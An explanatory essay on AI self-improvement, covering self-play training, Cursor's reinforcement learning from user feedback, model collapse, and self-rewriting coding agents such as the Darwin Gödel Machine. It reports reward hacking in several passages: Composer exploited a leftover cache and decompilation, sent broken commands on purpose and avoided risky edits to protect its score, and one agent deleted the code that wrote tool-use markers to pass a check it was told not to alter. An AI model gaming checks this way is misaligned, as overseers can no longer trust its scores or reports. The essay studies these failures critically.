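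In the older approach, a model imitates worked solutions from experts or a stronger model. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, point out that the best models have no stronger model to copy. Training on checked answers removes the need for worked solutions, but somebody still has to supply the problems, and a problem stops being useful once the model always solves it. Programs that learned Go by playing themselves didn't have this difficulty, because their opponent improved as they did.

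Zhao and colleagues therefore had the model write its own problems. Each consists of a short program, an input and the output that the program produces from it. Hiding one part makes a puzzle:

- Given the program and the input, predict the output.
- Given the program and the output, find an input that would produce it.
- Given some inputs and outputs and a short description, write the program.

The model proposes the program and the inputs, and Python runs the program to get the true output. The system throws out programs that crash, use risky packages or give a different output on a second run. The process started with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

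The same model also earns a reward for the problems it writes. If it solves a fraction *s* of its attempts at a problem, the reward for having written that problem is

1 − *s* when *s* is between 0 and 1, and 0 when *s* is exactly 0 or 1.

The writer's reward for a problem is 0.75 if the solver succeeds in two of eight attempts, and 0.25 if it succeeds in six. The reward is zero if the solver always or never succeeds. This steadily pushes the writer toward problems just within the solver's reach. Self-play had the same effect in Go without anyone having to design it.

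The researchers tried the method on several small models and averaged their scores on standard coding and maths tests.

| Starting model (billions of weights) | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder (3) | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder (7) | 40.2 | 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder (14) | 40.1 | 53.3 | 13.2 |

The version with 7 billion weights beat the best earlier model of its size by 1.8 points, although the earlier models had trained on thousands of problems that people had collected. The title refers only to this last stage of training. Qwen and Llama had already trained on enormous amounts of human writing and code. Llama gained 3.2 points while a slightly smaller Qwen model gained 10.2, which suggests that the loop mostly builds on what the starting model had already learned.

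On puzzles of the kind they had trained on, the smallest Qwen model levelled off, while the two larger ones were still improving after 200 training steps. Larger models gained more, but the researchers chose the sizes, and training didn't change how many weights a model had. The result therefore doesn't show that each gain makes the next one easier, which is the fifth step of the popular argument.

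By 2026, companies were using the idea in products. Cursor, a start-up that makes a popular programming tool, trains its own coding models, called Composer. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, reports that the model began to solve most of its training problems, so the company selected and created harder ones during the run. To create some of them, an agent removes a feature from a working program without breaking the rest. The model must then rebuild the feature, and the program's existing tests check the result. Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many artificial tasks as the previous version.

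The larger supply brought new ways to cheat. In one task, the model found a leftover cache file and used it to work out what the deleted function had looked like. In another, it decompiled Java code into a readable form to reconstruct the interface of third-party software. The tests could not detect either case, but Cursor caught both with separate monitoring tools.

Cursor also trains Composer 2.5 in a way that resembles how AlphaGo Zero learned from its search. Both models learn to do on their own what they first did with extra help. When Composer 2.5 tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, the training system inserts a hint that lists the available tools and records how the model's probabilities change. It then trains the model to behave the same way without the hint.

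### Writing study material, and forgetting

A claims model would have to learn from documents that don't pose a problem with a known answer, such as a new policy wording or a builder's price list. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) tests a method called SEAL, in which a model writes its own study material. The model reads a passage and writes statements that follow from it. A copy of the model trains on those statements and then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The researchers keep the study material that led to the best answers and train the model to write more material like it.

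A model trained on the bare passages answered 33.5 per cent of the questions correctly. After two rounds of practice at writing study material, it answered 47.0 per cent correctly. Training on material written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, gave 46.3 per cent, so the small model had learned to write study material for itself at least as well as GPT-4.1 could.

When the model was trained on one passage after another, its answers about the earlier passages got worse, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A model doesn't store each thing it knows in a separate place, so training on something new changes numbers that older knowledge depends on. A file of notes doesn't have this problem, because adding a line leaves the others intact.

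Checking answers does not prevent damage to other skills, because the checker covers only the task being trained. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, a coding model that other researchers had trained on 22,000 coding problems rose from 19.9 to 27.5 on one coding test but fell from 40.0 to 27.5 on a set of competition maths problems. Absolute Zero's 7-billion-weight general model lost 1.9 points on one coding test while improving on the others. That loss may be noise, and the larger fall in maths was measured on a fairly small test. Mixing old material into the new training usually limits the loss, but it uses more compute and protects only the skills that someone thought to include. A company that retrains a model every few hours also has to test its old skills that often.

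### Cursor retrains its models on what users do

Most paid work has no automatic test, so some companies train their models on customers' responses instead. The most detailed public accounts come from Cursor, and nobody independent has confirmed the results.

Cursor's first model of this kind, Tab, watches a programmer type and suggests the next change. The programmer accepts it by pressing the Tab key or ignores it by carrying on. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, puts the volume at more than 400 million requests a day. He illustrates the reward with a simple case in which Cursor wants a suggestion to appear only if the user has at least a 25 per cent chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion then scores 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and silence 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected score for speaking up is

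0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

which is positive only when *p* is above 25 per cent. The model learns to stay silent otherwise, though nobody has told it what the chance is. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also takes the size of the suggestion into account.

The mathematics behind this training requires data from the current version of the model, because what users accepted from an earlier version doesn't show how good the current one is. Cursor therefore releases a new version, collects users' reactions to it, trains on them and releases again. In September 2025, releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

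The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to ignore. That is useful to people who type all day, but it suggests that Tab had mainly learned when not to make a suggestion.

In March 2026, Cursor described the same approach for Composer, which carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that the company can ship an improved version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, converts the users' reactions into rewards, updates all the weights and tests the new version. If it has not become noticeably worse at anything, Cursor releases it.

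In a test that gave different users different versions of Composer, the code it wrote stayed in the user's project 2.28 per cent more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and waiting time fell by 10.3 per cent. These gains are modest for a model that can be replaced every five hours. Jackson and colleagues don't say how many versions produced them, so we know how often the model can be updated but not how much each update improves it.

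Composer also learned some behaviors that Cursor didn't want. At first Cursor discarded any session in which the model sent a malformed command to a tool, so Composer learned to send broken commands deliberately when it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a bad score. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose points for code it had not written. Without a correction, it would have edited less and less. Staff noticed both habits and changed how they calculated the reward.

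People at Cursor run this loop. They decide what earns a reward, write the tests, set the rule for releasing a version and repair the reward when the model exploits it. Composer supplies the attempts. Cursor does not train its models from scratch. Composer 2.5 started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. SpaceX, which had merged with Elon Musk's xAI, bought Cursor for $60 billion in August 2026, according to Engadget's *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that Cursor was renamed Grok Build in November. People made these changes, which greatly altered the compute available to the loop.

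### How much a checker's mistakes cost

Cursor's checker, like most, can make mistakes. For example, if a model gets 60 per cent of its attempts right and the checker passes 90 per cent of those, 54 of every 100 attempts are right and pass.

If the checker also passes 10 per cent of the 40 wrong attempts, 4 of those get through. The company keeps 58 attempts, and 54 of the 58, or 93 per cent, are right. If the checker passes 60 per cent of the wrong attempts, 24 get through, and only 54 of 78, or 69 per cent, are right. In general, when a share *q* of attempts is right and the checker passes a share *a* of right attempts and *b* of wrong ones, the share of right answers in the kept data is

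*qa* / (*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*).

Even 69 per cent is better than 60, but whether a poor checker only slows the loop depends on which mistakes it passes. If it errs at random, each round filters out more of the wrong answers. But it may have a blind spot and pass the same kinds of mistake every time. Suppose that 24 of the 40 wrong attempts are of a kind it always passes and the other 16 are of a kind it always catches. The first round gives the same result as before, but later rounds diverge from the random case if each new model produces right and wrong answers in the proportions of its training data.

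| Checker | At the start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes 10% of wrong answers, at random | 60% right | 93% | 99% | 99.9% |
| Passes 60% of wrong answers, at random | 60% right | 69% | 77% | 84% |
| Passes 60% of wrong answers, always the same kinds | 60% right | 69% | 67% | 65% |

In the last row the model gets slightly worse after the first round, because the checker rejects a tenth of the right answers and none of the errors it cannot detect. The share of attempts that pass the checker rises from 78 per cent to 93, so anyone who watched only its verdicts would think that training was going well. Composer's broken commands were a mistake of this kind. They recurred because the scoring could not detect them, and training made them more common until a person noticed.

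### What could check a claims model?

The easiest way for the insurer to check the model's payments is to look for complaints, but not everyone who is paid too little will complain, and householders who are paid too much, like fraudsters who succeed, certainly won't. Rewarding the model for closing files without complaint would therefore teach it to overpay. The cost would appear in the insurer's annual accounts, but nothing would link it to the files responsible.

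Other errors are discovered, but late. A repair for which the agent approved too little money may fail the following winter, and a dispute over a refused claim can last even longer. By contrast, Composer's users usually react within an hour of an edit. Cursor could complete about 1,750 five-hour cycles in a year, while an insurer that had to wait six months for reliable outcomes could complete two. Those outcomes would also concern a model that the company had probably replaced by then.

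Jackson and colleagues expect something similar in programming as agents take on longer tasks. Users will respond less often, but each response should be a more reliable guide because it will concern a finished piece of work. Such feedback would help somewhat with claims too. The insurer could also have experienced adjusters settle a random sample of files again, without seeing the agent's decisions, and train the model on the comparison. This would catch overpayments, which complaints would not reveal. But the process would again depend on people, and the number of files they could review each week would limit how fast the model learned.

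The insurer also can't copy DeepMind and run millions of practice cases. It can easily invent claims files, but it has no program that can predict what would really have happened to the ceiling. Jackson and colleagues have a milder version of this problem with code, where they find it much easier to simulate the computer than the person using it.

### Can a model live on its own output?

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of language models, each on unchecked text written by the previous one. Quality fell from one generation to the next. Rare content disappeared first, and later models produced increasingly narrow and strange text.

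Chance alone can cause this. Suppose one claim in a thousand involves subsidence over an old mine. If a model writes 1,000 imaginary files in the right proportions, there is a 37 per cent chance (0.999 to the power of 1,000) that none of them mentions a mine. A successor trained only on those files would have no examples of such claims and would never write one. Each later generation can lose more kinds of claim, and the lost kinds do not return.

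Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that this result depends on throwing away the old data. They kept the original real data and added each generation's output to it, and the models did not collapse. For a simple statistical model they could prove why. If the first round of training leaves an error of *E*, replacing the data every time makes the error grow in step with the number of rounds, so it reaches 10*E* after ten. If the data accumulate, each new batch is a smaller part of the whole, and the error after *n* rounds is at most

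*E* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²),

which never exceeds about 1.64*E*.

The reply is convincing when applied to AI companies, which have no reason to delete their human text. It shows that training on a model's own output does not have to make later models worse. But it gives no reason to expect unchecked output to make them better, since even when the human text is kept, the error is no smaller than it was after the first round.

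AlphaGo Zero improved without any human games because the result of each game it played added information from outside the network. Absolute Zero got such information by running code in Python. A model's own output is useful for training to the extent that something outside the model has separated the good output from the bad. Collapse is fairly unlikely for a company with a good checker, but more likely for the insurer, because its checker would be weakest on the rare and complicated claims that a model is most likely to lose the ability to handle.

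### Better at the task, or better at training?

Some of the gains in this loop feed back into it. As AlphaGo Zero's network grew stronger, it produced better games to train on. But DeepMind had written the learning rule, the search and the network design, and the program could not change any of them, however well it played. People made the improvements to the method between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. The program's skill was also no use for other tasks. DeepMind trained AlphaZero separately for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

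Absolute Zero and SEAL come closer to recursive self-improvement because they train the model to do part of the trainer's job. Absolute Zero rewards the model for writing instructive problems, and SEAL's rise from 33.5 to 47.0 per cent reflects how much better the model became at preparing its own training material. In SEAL, researchers still designed the training procedure, and people wrote the questions used to test the result. For the process to speed up by itself, better training material would have to produce a model that was better still at writing it, with a larger gain each round. Two rounds of SEAL are too few to show such a trend, and the smallest Qwen model in Absolute Zero levelled off.

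Something similar may be happening from one generation of models to the next. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) consider it plausible that AI is already creating better training data for its successors, through models that reason at length before they answer. They also think data that models generate by acting in simulations and in the real world might make up for a shortage of good human text. In that case, the improvement passes to a new model, and the company decides what to build from it.

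Whether this kind of training leads to self-improvement depends more on the task than on the training loop. Cursor researcher Federico Cassano says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the company cares about only one task, software engineering inside Cursor. But training on code can improve other skills. Absolute Zero's 7-billion-weight coding model practised only on programming puzzles, and its average maths score rose by 15.2 points, three times its gain in coding. Training systems are also made of code, so a model that gets better at programming, unlike one that gets better at settling claims, might help with its own next round of training if a company lets it work on the software that trains it.

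## Coding agents that rewrite their own program

A model that programs well can also work on its own scaffold, which is ordinary code that a coding agent can open, change and run. This is the most literal kind of self-improvement, because the program edits itself.

### From proof to testing

The idea is older than language models. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of itself on one condition. It must first prove, as a mathematician proves a theorem, that the rewrite will raise its expected utility, a number that measures how well it can expect to do by its own goal. If *U* stands for expected utility, the proof has to establish that

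*U*(rewrite now) > *U*(carry on unchanged).

A Gödel machine that keeps its current program continues to search for rewrites, so the value of keeping it includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) notes that a rewrite may also alter the part of the program that searches for proofs. The machine could therefore get better at finding its own improvements.

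Nobody managed to build a useful program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change helps. Yampolskiy groups this design with methods that search every possible program up to some length for one that provably helps. Such a search will find an improvement if there is one, but there are more than 10^96 possible programs of just 40 characters. Proving that a change helps is also difficult. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that gains a new tool for running tests. Whether the tool helps depends on how the agent's model was trained and on the tasks it receives, and a tool that suits one set-up may confuse the agent in another. No known theory of language models would let anyone derive the answer. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) dates the first feasible versions of the idea to the arrival of capable language-model agents,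 and those versions do not require proof.

Eric Zelikman and three colleagues published an early example, the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), in 2023. It starts with a short program, the improver, which prompts a language model for better versions of another program and keeps the version that scores best. The researchers then ran the improver on its own code and judged each new improver by the programs it produced. Zhang and colleagues object that the tasks in such systems don't always require the skills needed for self-improvement, and their own system uses tasks that do.

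### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine begins with a single, deliberately simple coding agent. It has one tool for running commands and another for editing files, and the editing tool can only display or replace a whole file at a time. Every version of the agent goes into an archive, and each round adds at most one more:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring.
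2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task it failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up like a request to a software engineer.
3. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code. The edited copy is the child.
4. The child attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising agents go on to a larger set.
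5. The child joins the archive if it still works, even if it scored below its parent.

The first step uses a formula. An agent that solves a share *α* of its tasks and has *n* working children gets the weight

*w* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*α* − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*),

and its chance of selection is proportional to *w*. An agent that solves 50 per cent of its tasks and has four children gets 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves 40 per cent and has no children gets 0.27, so the system is nearly three times as likely to pick the weaker agent. This matters because a change that lowers the score today may make a better change possible later. The lineage of the best agent in the main experiment twice dipped below its parent's score, at rounds 4 and 56.

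Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench contains real problems reported in Python projects, and Polyglot contains smaller exercises in several programming languages. The researchers also ran versions of the system with one part changed, to see which parts of the design mattered.

| Version | SWE-bench, % solved | Polyglot, % solved |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
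| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Always picks the top scorer as parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| The starting agent makes every change | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| No archive, always edits the latest version | 23.0 | 14.0 |

The changes would look familiar to programmers. The agent learned to view a file by line and to replace one piece of text without overwriting the rest. It also began to try a problem several times, taking its earlier attempts into account, and to have a model choose the best attempt.

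Removing the archive lowered scores the most, because one bad edit then harmed every later version. The fourth row matters more for recursive self-improvement. In that version, the child agents still improved, but the agent that edited them stayed the same throughout. It gained 19 points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 30 and 24 for the full system. So most of the gain came from ordinary trial and error, and at most about two fifths came from letting improved agents do the editing.

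Even that share is uncertain, because the full system cost more to run. Its run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while each comparison run cost about $10,000 for the same number of rounds. The better agents also tended to cost more to run, and when an agent tries a task several times and picks the best answer, part of its score comes from paying for the extra attempts.

The Polyglot score was also lower on the full benchmark. The agent that scored 38.0 per cent on the 50 tasks the system used to compare agents solved 30.7 per cent of the full set, against 14.2 per cent for the starting agent. Doubling the score is still a large gain, and three repeat runs on the 50 tasks gave similar results.

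### The model stayed the same

None of this changed the model's weights. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the new code in round 80 as it had in round 1. Zhang and colleagues say such a system could in principle rewrite the script that trains its model, but they left this out because training is expensive.

They did test what happened when a different model ran the finished program.

| Benchmark | Model running the agent | Starting program, % | Rewritten program, % |
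|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| Polyglot | o3-mini, as in the original run | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0 | 33.3 |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6 | 36.8 |

On SWE-bench the rewritten program also worked well with other models, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better with it than the model it was developed for. On Polyglot it barely improved the scores of the two Claude models. The rewriting had probably fixed problems that o3-mini had with the original program but the Claude models did not. Switching the starting agent to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any of the 80 rounds, would have given a score of 32.0 per cent, slightly higher than the self-improved agent's.

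Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that newer models need simpler scaffolds on current coding benchmarks. They expect harder tasks to still require some parts, such as external memory and ways of checking work. That seems right, but it also means that each new model may make some of an agent's changes to its own program unnecessary.

### Agents that change how they make changes

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the fact that its task happens to be coding, which is also the skill it needs to edit its own program, so practice at one helps with the other. An agent that got better at writing poetry would not, for that reason, get better at rewriting itself. People also set the instructions for proposing changes, and the agent could not alter them.

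Several successors loosen these limits. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Live-SWE-agent rewrites its own tools while working on a task. The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by how well all its descendants perform, since an agent that scores well may produce descendants that score poorly.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, go furthest in letting an agent change the procedure by which it improves. A hyperagent is one program with two parts: a task agent that does the job and a meta agent that can edit both the task agent's code and its own. The meta agent's only initial instruction is to modify any part of the code.

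Hyperagents did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine on Polyglot, but the two differed on other tasks, such as predicting whether a scientific conference had accepted or rejected a paper. On that task, the original Darwin Gödel Machine scored 0 after 100 rounds. It reached 59 per cent when people rewrote its instructions for the task, while hyperagents reached 71 per cent without such help. Results varied too much between runs to say which of these two methods is better, but hyperagents did not need people to customise them for the task.

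They reached these results partly by building their own tools. Without being told to, meta agents wrote code to record each generation's scores and created a memory file for conclusions, such as which version had been too harsh. Claudius kept similar notes in its shop, but the meta agents' notes are about how to improve the program.

### Does the improved agent make better improvements?

A higher score doesn't settle this, because an agent can get better at a task and no better at editing code. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured the second skill separately. They take a meta agent, freeze it, and let it produce up to 50 new versions of a task agent. Its mark is

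gain = (score of the best version) − (score of the task agent it started from).

The agents had to match human experts' grades for solutions to olympiad maths problems, a task none of the agents had seen before. Some had come from earlier runs on conference papers and on training a simulated robot.

| What came from the earlier runs | Median gain over five runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 |
| The task agent only | 0.10 |
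| The meta agent only | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

Here a gain of 0.62 means the share of grades matching the experts' rose by 62 percentage points. The result is the clearest evidence so far that a program can rewrite itself to get better at making improvements, and that this skill carries over to a different kind of work. Meta agents from the older system gained nothing on the same test. The experiment is weaker evidence about other models, since the meta agents ran only on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

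Part of the 62-point gain, though, came from fixing the format of the answers. The starting task agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required form, so correcting this let the model get credit for what it could already do. The unimproved meta agent usually failed to make even this fix in 50 attempts.

The longer runs show no sign that such gains compound. Hyperagents from the earlier runs that kept rewriting themselves for 200 rounds reached 0.64, hardly more than the 0.63 that frozen ones had reached in 50. Hyperagents that started from scratch reached 0.61 in 200 rounds, and the difference is within the noise. The earlier experience gave the agents a head start but had little effect on their final score.

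Zhang and colleagues report that improvement levelled off within a few hundred rounds in all their settings, and say they have not shown self-accelerating improvement. They suspect that the fixed set of tasks and the fixed scoring caused the levelling off. The frozen model is another plausible cause, because once the program lets the model do nearly all it can on a task, further editing can add little.

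Letting the agent change more of the process did not remove the limit. In one experiment, hyperagents could also rewrite the rule for choosing parents. They started from random choice, which averaged 0.43 on two tasks, and invented rules that averaged 0.49. The rule that people had designed averaged 0.53. With five runs each, these differences could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the agents found a better way to search than their designers had.

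### Chiang's compilers

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang had predicted this kind of ceiling. In *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, a 2021 essay in *The New Yorker*, he compares self-improving AI to a compiler, the program that translates the code people write into instructions a processor can run. A compiler is itself a program, so it can compile itself, and this can make it better. Suppose programmers write the source code of a new compiler that produces faster programs, but have only an old, slow compiler to translate it:

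1. The old compiler translates the new source code. The resulting compiler produces fast programs but runs slowly, because the old one built it.
2. This compiler translates the same source code again. The result produces fast programs and also runs fast.
3. A third pass produces the same compiler as the second.

The gains stop because every pass starts from the same source code. Further gains require new ideas about how to compile, which rerunning the compiler doesn't produce.

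The comparison with a compiler fits agents that edit only their scaffolds rather well, because the models that supply the ideas for changes stay fixed, as the compiler's source code does. One difference is that a compiler has to preserve what a program does, so it can't invent a new method. The Darwin Gödel Machine did alter what its program does, and it kept finding useful changes for dozens of rounds, using test results to identify which ones worked. Agents of this kind also take a few hundred rounds to level off, while a compiler takes two.

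Chiang's compiler analogy is much weaker as a forecast for AI companies, which can change the model too. Doing so improves the part that supplies the ideas, and a compiler has no equivalent part. Chiang also doesn't say where the limit lies. Genewein and colleagues accept that growth in finite systems usually slows into an S-shaped curve, but say that nobody knows where this would happen once AI automates AI research. A process can level off and still end far above human ability. Whether it does depends on particular bottlenecks, which can't be determined from an analogy with compilers.

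### A claims agent that edits its own workflow

The insurer could let its agent try this today, because the agent needs access only to its scaffold. People wrote the rule about checking prices in Anthropic's shop, but a claims agent that edited its own program might find such a rule itself. It could add a step that compares a builder's estimate with his past final bills, add another that asks for a second opinion on large sums, or build a tool that finds the relevant clause in a policy.

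The conference-paper task gives some idea of what to expect with insurance claims, because both involve reading a long document and accepting or rejecting it. The hyperagents moved from vague instructions to checklists and explicit decision rules, but one version accepted 99 per cent of the papers and was right about half the time. The hyperagent had written code to detect lopsided decisions, and after it corrected the problem, accuracy rose to 63 per cent. An insurer would have to test new versions on old claims, because a version with this fault would pay nearly every new one.

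Those files need correct answers, because from past decisions alone the agent would learn to repeat the adjusters' mistakes, just as the paper-reviewing agents learned to match whatever the conferences had decided. The blind second settlements could be used for training and would also make a better test.

The insurer would also need many more files than it might expect. Suppose the agent gets 80 per cent of files right and produces 80 versions of itself, none of them better. If the insurer tries each version on 60 files, the best one will typically get about 55 right, or 92 per cent, by luck alone. Such luck is probably part of why the Polyglot score fell from 38.0 to 30.7 on the full benchmark. The insurer can avoid this problem by setting aside, say, 2,000 files that the agent never sees and using them once, on the final version. Chance would then usually shift the result by only about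 one percentage point.

The agent must also be unable to tamper with the test. In a side experiment, Zhang, Hu and colleagues tried to stop their coding agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. The checker looked for special markers in the agent's records. One agent got a perfect score by deleting the code that wrote the markers, although it had been told not to change the markers. A claims agent could pass a similar check by logging "policy checked" on every file without opening the policy. The insurer should therefore score the sums the agent approves and ignore its account of how it reached them.

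With such a test, the agent could plausibly make fewer errors after a few dozen rounds. Getting better at settling claims would not make it better at rewriting itself, because settling claims, like writing poetry, is unlike programming. The insurer could borrow a meta agent that had already improved on other work, which would save some early rounds. After that, the rented model would limit further improvement. When the AI company releases a new model, the insurer should first test it with the original workflow, since the new model alone might improve results as much as all the rewriting did.

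## AI that speeds up the code used to train AI

The AI company can use its current model to improve the code that will train the next one, while the insurer has to wait for a better model. Agents are well suited to this job because they can run the code, time it and test whether the result is still correct, and these checks are quick and usually accurate. Any gain also carries over to later models.

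### Anthropic's training-code test

Anthropic gives each new model it releases some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The new model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again, and the rewritten code must pass the same correctness checks as the original. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

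The task stayed the same, so the rise from 3 to 52 times is good evidence that the models improved at this kind of work. The 52-fold figure alone is much less informative, because it depends on how slow the original code was. In AlgoTune, a benchmark for speeding up numerical programs, an agent achieved one of the largest gains, 142-fold, by replacing plain Python with calls to a standard, highly tuned library. Anthropic warns against reading its figure as a speed-up of real training. The human comparison also stops at a 4-fold speed-up, so it doesn't show how much the same researcher could speed up the code in a month.

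Anthropic's wider assessment is much more modest. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, rates the model as comparable at AI research to Mythos 5, one of the company's strongest models. It also states that Opus 5 is not close to replacing Anthropic's research scientists and engineers and does not cross the company's threshold for a dramatic acceleration caused by AI.

### Why a fast part leaves a slow whole

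Suppose a home-insurance claim takes 20 days from the first phone call to the payment, and the agent spends one of those days reading and deciding. If the agent becomes 52 times faster, the claim still takes about 19 days, because the builder works no faster.

Training works the same way. A training run has many steps, such as loading text, computing the model's predictions, passing data between chips and adjusting the weights. If one step takes a share *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, the run as a whole becomes

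1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a step takes 30 per cent of the time and becomes 52 times faster, the run takes 0.7 + 0.3/52, or about 0.706, of its former time, so training as a whole is about 1.42 times faster. If the step took no time at all, the figure would be 1/0.7, or about 1.43, and no further work on that step could raise it.

| Step's share of training time | Whole run if the step is 3 times faster | If it is 52 times faster | If it takes no time |
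|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.03 times faster | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 30% | 1.25 times faster | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| 90% | 2.5 times faster | 8.5 | 10 |

In the middle row, increasing the step's speedup from 3 times to 52 times raises the speed of training only from 1.25 to 1.42 times the original. The step then takes less than 1 per cent of the training time, so doubling its speed again would save less than half a per cent.

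The 52-fold speedup in the example comes from Anthropic's test, which timed a whole small program. Engineers at large AI companies have already heavily optimized their training code, so a 52-fold speedup of any important step is unlikely.

Even so, a 1.42-fold gain would be valuable. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, meaning that reaching a given level of capability takes about a third as much training compute as it did a year earlier. At that rate, making training 1.42 times faster is worth just under four months of ordinary progress. A company that gets such a gain once is about four months ahead of where it would have been, but it doesn't progress any faster afterwards unless it finds another.

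### AlphaEvolve and autoresearch

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, runs on Google's Gemini models and has worked on the code that trains them. Gemini proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for more changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine searches in a similar way, but it edits its own program rather than other software.

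*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) describes two of the results Google reported in 2025. AlphaEvolve made an important kernel in Gemini's training 23 per cent faster. (A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a chip, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers.) AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for scheduling jobs on Google's computers, which recovered 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide compute.

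The kernel is an example of a model speeding up the training of its successors, but the effect is small because the kernel accounts for only part of the training time (Amdahl's law). A kernel that becomes 23 per cent faster takes 1/1.23, or 81 per cent, of its former time. The saving would therefore be 19 per cent if the kernel had accounted for all of Gemini's training time, and less than 1 per cent if it had accounted for 5 per cent. The scheduling rule probably freed a great many machines, but Google can recover that 0.7 per cent only once.

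Autoresearch, a script that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026, does a small version of this work. An agent edits code that trains a small language model, runs the training for about five minutes on one chip, and keeps the edit if the model predicts text better. Cunningham and Shetty report that the agent tried about 700 changes over about two days and kept around 20. Together, the changes it kept cut the time needed to match GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, by about 11 per cent.

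Each successful edit therefore contributed about half a per cent on average, and about 97 per cent of the attempts failed. The result is still impressive, because Karpathy had worked on this code himself and had not found these improvements. He considers them real, though not novel research. Most adjusted numerical settings, and some only changed the random seed, the number that determines the chance events in a training run. A new seed can raise a score by luck, just as one of the insurer's 80 equally good workflows scored highest by luck, and such a gain will not carry over to another model.

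### What $10,000 of agent work achieves

Autoresearch started from one person's code. A harder test is to improve code that many skilled people have already competed to speed up, as in the NanoGPT speedrun. In this public contest, contributors try to train a language model with 124 million weights to a fixed standard of prediction as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

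In April, METR (2026) sorted the records by where their ideas came from. Techniques imported from papers and software libraries sped up training by a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing ideas by a factor of 3.0, and inventions made during the contest by a factor of 1.6. One of the inventions was Muon, a rule for adjusting the weights, which the makers of much larger models such as Kimi K2 later adopted. METR warns that other tricks from such a small model may not work on a large one.

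The contest's official history credits four of the records partly to AI agents. METR rated none of the four as deep. One agent combined two operations on the chip and gained about 0.9 per cent. Another found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, which people had missed for months. METR does not conclude that agents have shallower ideas than people, because recent human records looked much the same, and nobody has published how many failed attempts came before the four successes.

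Three months later, METR (2026) ran its own agents on the contest to see what they could achieve for a given amount of money. It first estimated the cost of human progress. Two leading contributors recalled spending 142 hours, mostly on ideas that failed, to set six records that together gained 9.8 per cent. From this and other evidence, METR estimated that each 1 per cent gain took about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500.

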